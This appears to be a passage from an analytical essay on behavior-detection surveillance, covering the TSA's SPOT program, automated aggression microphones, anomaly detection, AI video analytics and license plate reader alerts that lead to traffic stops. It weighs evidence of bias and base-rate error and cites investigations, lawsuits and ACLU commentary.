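HSToday reported that the TSA started training screeners on the revised list in August 2017. Early in the fiscal year that began that October, the agency ended the stand-alone program and abolished the job of behavior detection officer. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), screeners trained in behavior detection continued to use it, mostly to support dog teams. In October 2019 the TSA added checks for unlawful profiling to its supervisors' checklists, so some form of behavior detection evidently still existed then. It is unclear whether any of it survives in 2026.

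### How invalid signs let prejudice in

In his October 2018 post, Stanley extends his complaint about polygraph examiners to SPOT. If the signs are vague and common, nearly everyone shows some of them, so officers can't use the list to decide whom to stop. They then rely on their own impressions, which for some officers means racial bias, and the program's scientific appearance hides that bias.

The GAO's findings support the first part of this argument. Of 25 officers it interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. Among 2,199 officers, the number of passengers taken aside ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals over two years. Personal judgment can't explain all of this variation, since the airport where an officer worked explained more of it than any other factor. The TSA suggested that this was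 because airports differ in their passengers and in how readily the police respond. But the agency had never tested whether two officers watching the same person would see the same signs.

Whether prejudice filled the gap is harder to establish. The most directly relevant study, which the GAO also describes, examined a similar program in another country in 2010. Passengers whom officers had selected for their behavior were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questioning by airport security. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had the same physical attributes. They concluded that the first result came more from profiling than from observing behavior. The sample was small, but the finding is what we would expect if Stanley is right.

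The clearest case in the United States comes from Newark. According to the ACLU's account of TSA records, an investigation found that a manager had directed officers to single out Dominicans, Mexicans and Puerto Ricans and to report behaviors that passengers hadn't shown. (The GAO reports that the TSA fired the manager, while the ACLU describes a demotion, which a judge upheld.) The case doesn't quite fit Stanley's account, in which officers fall back on impressions because they lack a better guide. The manager had already decided whom to stop and used the signs as an excuse. Vague signs made that easier, since it is hard to prove that a passenger didn't look nervous.

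Other investigations were less conclusive. In Honolulu, the TSA found too little evidence to support claims that two officers were targeting Latino passengers. One of their colleagues had suspected an officer of targeting undocumented immigrants but did not report it because he thought the program was very subjective. In Boston, the department's inspector general found no sign that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". Of the 25 officers the GAO asked about profiling, 20 said they had not seen it and five said it was happening at their airports.

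The TSA could not settle the profiling allegations because its database of SPOT referrals had no field for race. In Chicago, investigators looking into alleged profiling of people of Middle Eastern descent relied mainly on data about nine passengers whom officers had referred to the police. TSA staff later reviewed 2,059 civil rights complaints from October 2015 through February 2018 and found indications of possible discrimination and unprofessional conduct in about half. These complaints don't settle the allegations about behavior detection either, because GAO notes that they concerned passenger screening in general.

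The choice of signs can also be prejudiced. One of the TSA's signs was a face pale from recently shaving off a beard. The ACLU found earlier police training material in which the same sign referred to Muslim men, and it argues that later lists kept the sign but dropped the reference. An officer who applied that sign consistently could still single out Muslims.

### FAST, and what officers' failures mean for software

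While SPOT was expanding, the Department of Homeland Security was also working on automating the job. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) project used contactless sensors to measure heart rate, breathing, eye movements, skin temperature, facial expressions, body movements and vocal pitch. It was supposed to use these signals to detect "malintent", the intention to cause harm.

In 2011 the department put FAST's accuracy in laboratory tests at around 70 percent. This figure is hard to interpret because researchers can't recruit real attackers. They have to use volunteers told to play the part, who may not react the way an attacker would. The figure also doesn't show how many innocent people the system would flag. FAST does not appear to have gone into routine use at airports.

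The GAO cites a 2008 review that JASON, a group of independent scientists, wrote for the Department of Defense. The review found no scientific evidence for using signs of fear or nervousness to infer what someone intends to do. The National Research Council reported the same year that scientists had not agreed that any behavioral or physiological monitoring was ready for use against terrorism. Both judgments are about inferring intentions from the body, so they apply to sensors as well as to officers.

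Still, a machine wouldn't necessarily fail because officers did. People get tired, disagree with one another and miss things, while software can apply the same rule to every passenger. It might also pick up facial expressions that last only milliseconds, which researchers otherwise have to find by checking video frame by frame. In 2013 the GAO said automated tools that combined such signals were promising but at an early stage. If SPOT's problems came mostly from its observers, better instruments could help a lot.

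The research suggests that the problem lies more in the signs themselves than in the officers looking for them. A 2011 meta-analysis by Maria Hartwig and Bond, which was in the TSA's files, examined why people are so bad at detecting lies. They found that the main problem is that the cues are only weakly related to lying, and that people rarely rely on the wrong ones. Software that measures fidgeting and eye contact more precisely would run into the same limit, so SPOT's record is good evidence against systems that automate its list. It is much weaker evidence against a system that uses signals officers never had, such as heart rate measured from a distance. Such a system needs its own tests on real travelers, run by people who don't know whom the software has flagged.

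Stanley fears that opaque algorithms will hide bias in the same way as SPOT, by making biased data look like an objective computer analysis. The bias in software would have to come from its rules or its training data. A model trained on SPOT's records, for example, would learn to imitate the officers' choices. Using arrests as the measure of success would hardly help, because the police mostly met passengers whom officers had already chosen. And since the referral records don't include race, the developer couldn't use them to check whether the model had learned to profile.

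## What tests and police use show about automated suspicion

Airport officers had to judge travelers by eye and ear, but by 2019 a school could pay about $1,000 for a ceiling microphone that supposedly detected aggression automatically. The Dutch company Sound Intelligence made the software, and Louroe Electronics of California sold it on microphones the size of a smoke detector. Hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, stores and prisons used the software, including more than 100 in the United States.

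### A microphone that listens for aggression

The software scores the sound in a room from zero to one, ignoring words. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, security staff get an alert. Each customer chooses the threshold.

ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019) was a joint investigation with Wired. Reporters bought a Louroe microphone, set it up according to Sound Intelligence's guidance and took it to a high school in Queens and another in Connecticut. Students played games in a library or common room. In smaller rooms they screamed on cue and read aloud from comic strips whose characters were frustrated, afraid or angry.

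A Connecticut student with a chest cold set off the detector by coughing. In Queens, it reacted to students cheering for a pizza delivery, shouting guesses at Pictionary and sometimes just laughing. But only 22 of the Queens students' 55 screams triggered it. The reporters concluded that the software tended to classify rough, strained, fairly high-pitched sounds as aggressive. An audiologist told them that happy speech shares many of these features with "hot anger", while quiet fury often has none of them.

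Sound Intelligence's chief executive, Derek van der Vorst, confirmed that the software registers rough tones as aggressive. He guaranteed that it would sometimes misread innocent behavior, but he was more worried about missing real violence. He questioned the finding that the detector missed screams, because very loud sounds in a small room can overwhelm a microphone and distort the recording. The reporters repeated the test in a larger space, and many screams still did not set off the alarm. Van der Vorst also said that Axis security cameras, which made up 90 percent of the detector's sales, ran newer versions of the software. ProPublica did not test those versions, but a South Carolina school district that used them got an alert when students loudly wished their friends a happy birthday.

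The students screamed because a reporter asked them to, not out of aggression, so the 33 undetected screams are not quite 33 missed threats. A three-year pilot at the Valley Hospital in New Jersey is more telling. Patients' loud voices and slamming cash registers set off the detectors there. After someone turned down the sensitivity, a man screamed and beat on a desk without triggering an alert, and the situation got worse until six security officers arrived. Adjusting the sensitivity can only trade false alarms for misses. Reducing both requires a score that separates angry people from merely noisy ones.

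Other customers were happier. An official at a Florida hospital said the software had spotted aggression before staff could press a panic button. A 2007 study compared alerts from microphones at 11 places in the Dutch city of Groningen with police reports and called the results "so impressive", though a Sound Intelligence researcher co-wrote it.

Stanley (2019) responded on July 1 in *Bogus “Aggression Detectors” Are Audio-Recording People In Public*. He had seen the Louroe product at a police conference the year before, thought it silly and doubted that any department would buy it. He now wanted school districts and state legislatures to ban such devices from schools. He cited the review of facial expression research by Barrett's panel and wrote that there was no reason to think voices were any different. That was a guess, and later speech experiments by El-Tawil and colleagues support it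 better for how excited a speaker feels than for how positive or negative the feeling is. His argument depended little on this guess, because the reporters had tested the product itself.

Stanley wrongly lists slamming lockers among the sounds that set off the aggression alarm. According to ProPublica, they set off a separate gunshot detector at a Nevada school.

In the post, Stanley objected to the microphones on privacy grounds before he questioned their accuracy. They let administrators store snippets of conversation indefinitely, and he feared that students would hold back from loud or passionate discussion in the hallways. A more accurate detector would not solve either problem.

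### Fights, oddities and intentions

The term "behavior detection" covers at least three software tasks: recognizing an action, such as a punch; flagging whatever departs from the norm, which engineers call anomaly detection; and trying to infer what somebody intends to do.

Recognizing an action is the most straightforward task because anyone who watches the footage can check the answer. Stanley cites researchers who built a collection of videos with and without fights and reported detecting the fights with nearly 90 percent accuracy. That accuracy may not hold in a school hallway, where fights are much rarer than in a test collection. But detecting a fight doesn't require a theory of emotion, so his complaint about missing science has little force here.

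Stanley's skepticism applies most directly to claims about detecting intent. One company claimed it could identify shoplifters before they stole anything, from "fidgeting, restlessness" and other body language. This is SPOT's method with a camera in place of the officer, and it relies on similarly weak cues. Some research on prediction is more modest. One paper proposed using live video to recognize a theft as early as possible once it is in progress. Such software can analyze part of the theft itself, which gives it much more to work with than a customer's restlessness.

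Anomaly detection needs no theory of the mind either. In the simpler version, someone lists the behaviors that count as abnormal, such as running, loitering, dropping a bag or walking against the flow of a crowd. In the other, which researchers call the "deviation approach", the software processes large amounts of ordinary video from one place and flags anything that differs too much from it.

Stanley mainly objects to how such systems would affect people. If cameras flag anything unusual, he argues, people will work out what counts as normal and monitor themselves to avoid setting off an alarm. He finds it hard to imagine a system that would produce more conformity. He also worries that a camera trained on what is normal in a very white suburb might flag a Black man who walks into it, though nobody programmed it to. Even if that were fixed, the camera could still flag clothes that are popular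 in Black communities.

In that example the software works as designed, since the man's appearance is unusual for the place. The mistake is to treat unusual as suspicious. More data could fix some cases. Stanley imagines a camera that mistakes an odd walk for drunkenness until it identifies the person and finds a record of a disability. This removes the false alarm, but only because the system can now identify everyone and has access to their medical history.

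### When two percent is too many

Vendors and academics often claim success rates above 90 percent. Stanley replies that even a one or two percent error rate can make a system dysfunctional when cameras monitor thousands of people. He gives no calculation, but one is easy to supply with invented numbers.

Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are real threats. The system flags 90 percent of the threats and 2 percent of everyone else:

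threats flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

innocent people flagged = 0.02 × 99,990 ≈ 2,000

p(threat | flagged) = 9 / (9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.4%

About one alert in 220 is correct. A vendor could still truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy, because the system classifies 98 percent of people correctly. By that measure, a camera that never flagged anyone would be 99.99 percent accurate.

The result depends heavily on the base rate and on how often the system flags innocent people:

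| Threats per 100,000 people | Share of innocent people flagged | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |

Halving the error rate barely helps when threats are rare. It would have to be about 200 times lower for even half of the system's alerts to be right. A 2 percent error rate may be tolerable for common events.

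Defenders reply that an alert only prompts a person to check. New York's Domain Awareness System is a police network with access to about 6,000 cameras. A Microsoft executive said, roughly, that its software alerts an officer when something looks suspicious under the rules the police have entered, and asks, "do you agree?"

This is a good reply when the check is quick and settles the matter. Stanley himself counts cameras that watch for drowning swimmers among the beneficial uses. A lifeguard can rule out a false alarm with a glance at the pool, and someone may die if an alarm is missed. A security guard can also dismiss a false fight alert by looking at the screen.

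Having a guard check the alerts works much less well for intent. If the software flags a man because he seems nervous, the guard who watches the footage sees only the same apparent nervousness. To learn more, someone has to question him, and if he is innocent, that questioning is the harm the check was supposed to prevent. Reviewing the 2,009 alerts in the example would also take 67 hours at two minutes each. A guard who dismissed them all without looking would be right more than 99 percent of the time but would miss all nine threats.

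### What large AI models change

By March 2025, most commercial surveillance cameras had some video analytics built in. In his post on large AI models that month, Stanley writes that the older software recognized only a narrow set of objects and often performed poorly. He quotes an industry figure who said companies had marketed it "way beyond real-life performance".

Stanley thinks vision language models are a big improvement. Older software had to train on huge numbers of pictures of each thing it was supposed to find. A newer model might recognize a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra resembles a horse with stripes. The newer models also seem much better at understanding a scene as a whole. They are also cheap to use, and Stanley put the cost of having Google's Gemini analyze video at roughly 10 cents an hour.

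Stanley has some evidence for calling these models unreliable. IPVM, a firm that analyzes the surveillance industry, tested a security company's new product built on such a model and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". The test was independent and used a real product, but those descriptions don't show how many alerts were false. Stanley also cites researchers who found that most models struggled to count or to understand where objects were relative to one another, and that they sometimes made things up. His complaints date from early 2025, and newer models may have fewer such faults. He also worries that people may stop double-checking a model that is usually right, so that its remaining errors turn into false accusations. That risk could grow as models improve.

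None of this appears to have changed Stanley's mind about reading emotions, since he never says the models' comments on people's feelings are correct. But he doesn't address a difficulty for his 2019 position. Barrett's panel thought face-reading software mainly lacked context, which Stanley says the new models handle much better. A model that is shown a funeral as well as a tearful face has more information than one shown only the face. Experiments would be needed to find out whether that is enough to tell what a mourner feels, and he cites none.

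Users can also give the models instructions in ordinary language. Stanley gives two troubling examples, one asking for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighborhood and the other whenever "someone is behaving suspiciously". The first is openly racist, so an outsider could at least find it and object. The second leaves the meaning of "suspiciously" to the model. A fight, an unusual coat or a nervous manner could each produce the same alert, and the guard might not know which had triggered it.

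### Suspicion from license plates

Stanley's latest examples involve license plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing vehicles along with the time and place. Flock Safety runs a large network of these cameras and makes the records available to police around the country. Officers have long used such records to look up vehicles they already suspect.

*Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, July 2025) discusses a February 2025 press release in which Flock announced Multi-State Insights, a feature that alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states. Another tool finds vehicles that often travel together. Stanley concluded that Flock had moved from helping police investigate suspicion to generating it. The press release doesn't clearly support that conclusion, because "suspect vehicles" could mean vehicles that police were already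 looking for. His criticism of Flock's secrecy is stronger, because nobody outside the company knew what data it had trained its algorithms on or how often they were wrong. He also feared that training on past criminal records would make people in heavily policed neighborhoods look suspicious.

In October 2026, Stanley supported his warning with a case. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes a long road trip that Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia, took in September 2025. An officer stopped her on the way from New Orleans to Florida, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane, and asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. She showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He relaxed, told her he worked for the FBI, and said he had seen suspicious travel patterns when he scanned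 her plate. He then showed her a map of the country with circles where cameras had recorded her car.

The officer had treated a gap in the camera data as evidence against her, thinking she was lying about New Orleans because his system had no record of her there. The human check eventually worked, and he let her go, but the check was a roadside interrogation, and she was lucky to have kept the pamphlet.

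Stanley writes that a surveillance system had "decided" that her travel was suspicious, but her account doesn't quite establish this. The officer may have received an automatic alert, or he may have looked at the map and decided for himself. Her account also doesn't identify the system. TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over because license plate cameras say their travel* notes that she did not mention Flock, and Stanley suggests that the stop may have been part of a Border Patrol program.

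The Texas case is better documented. Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, stayed overnight and drove home. A federal intelligence center alerted local police to the trip, and a Bexar County deputy stopped him for supposedly drifting out of his lane. According to Reason's *mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025), the deputy questioned him for 10 minutes and called for a drug dog. Officers said the dog had reacted, then searched his truck while he waited by the road for more than an hour. They found nothing, and dashcam footage showed that he had stayed in his lane.

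The human check that defenders point to failed badly here. At least two people, one at the intelligence center and one on the road, could have decided that an overnight business trip was not unusual, but instead each step became a reason for the next.

Schott sued, and on September 28, 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for running an unconstitutional traffic stop scheme, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). The institute represented Schott, but *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) also reported his win. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) explains that the verdict rested on findings that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy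 or custom. The verdict does not settle whether police may stop someone over a travel pattern if they are honest about the reason, or how often such patterns indicate a crime.

Flock had not answered the latest criticism when Gil (2026) reported on it in *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for ‘Suspicious’ Behavior*. The company says its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025, a figure Greenwood (2026) repeats in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*. That total does not separate travel-pattern alerts from ordinary searches for stolen cars, and it leaves out the innocent drivers whom police stopped.

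Police have defended such stops. The officer who stopped Knowles told her about people his team had caught with large sums of money. Police who targeted a man for driving back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan noted that marijuana is legal in Michigan. Gil reports that several other departments, including the Los Angeles police, have suspended or ended their contracts with Flock.

Sometimes the suspicion is correct. In 2022, police in Westchester County, New York, stopped David Zayas after software had examined his driving patterns, though he was not speeding or breaking any other traffic law. Carscoops reports that they found crack cocaine, cash and a pistol. Neither this case nor that of Schott's empty truck shows how accurate the systems are. The cases came to light through lawsuits, court records and reporters, and nobody has published how many drivers the systems flagged or how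 many of them had done anything wrong. The cases also concern location data rather than faces or bodies, so they add nothing to the evidence on whether a camera can detect anger or fear.

In 2019, Stanley argued mainly that emotion recognition lacked a scientific basis. That objection doesn't apply to plate readers, which usually record correctly where a car has been. He does ask whether anyone knows of driving patterns that are typical of criminals and wouldn't also flag far more innocent people, but he doesn't answer the question. His main complaint is now that police use these records to create suspicion where none existed. The 2019 report had already recommended against using video analytics this way.

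Better software would not resolve that complaint, and at least one judge has taken a similar view. TechSpot reports that in 2026 a judge in Oklahoma called a comparable stop unconstitutional mass surveillance, even though police had found 91 pounds of methamphetamine in the car.
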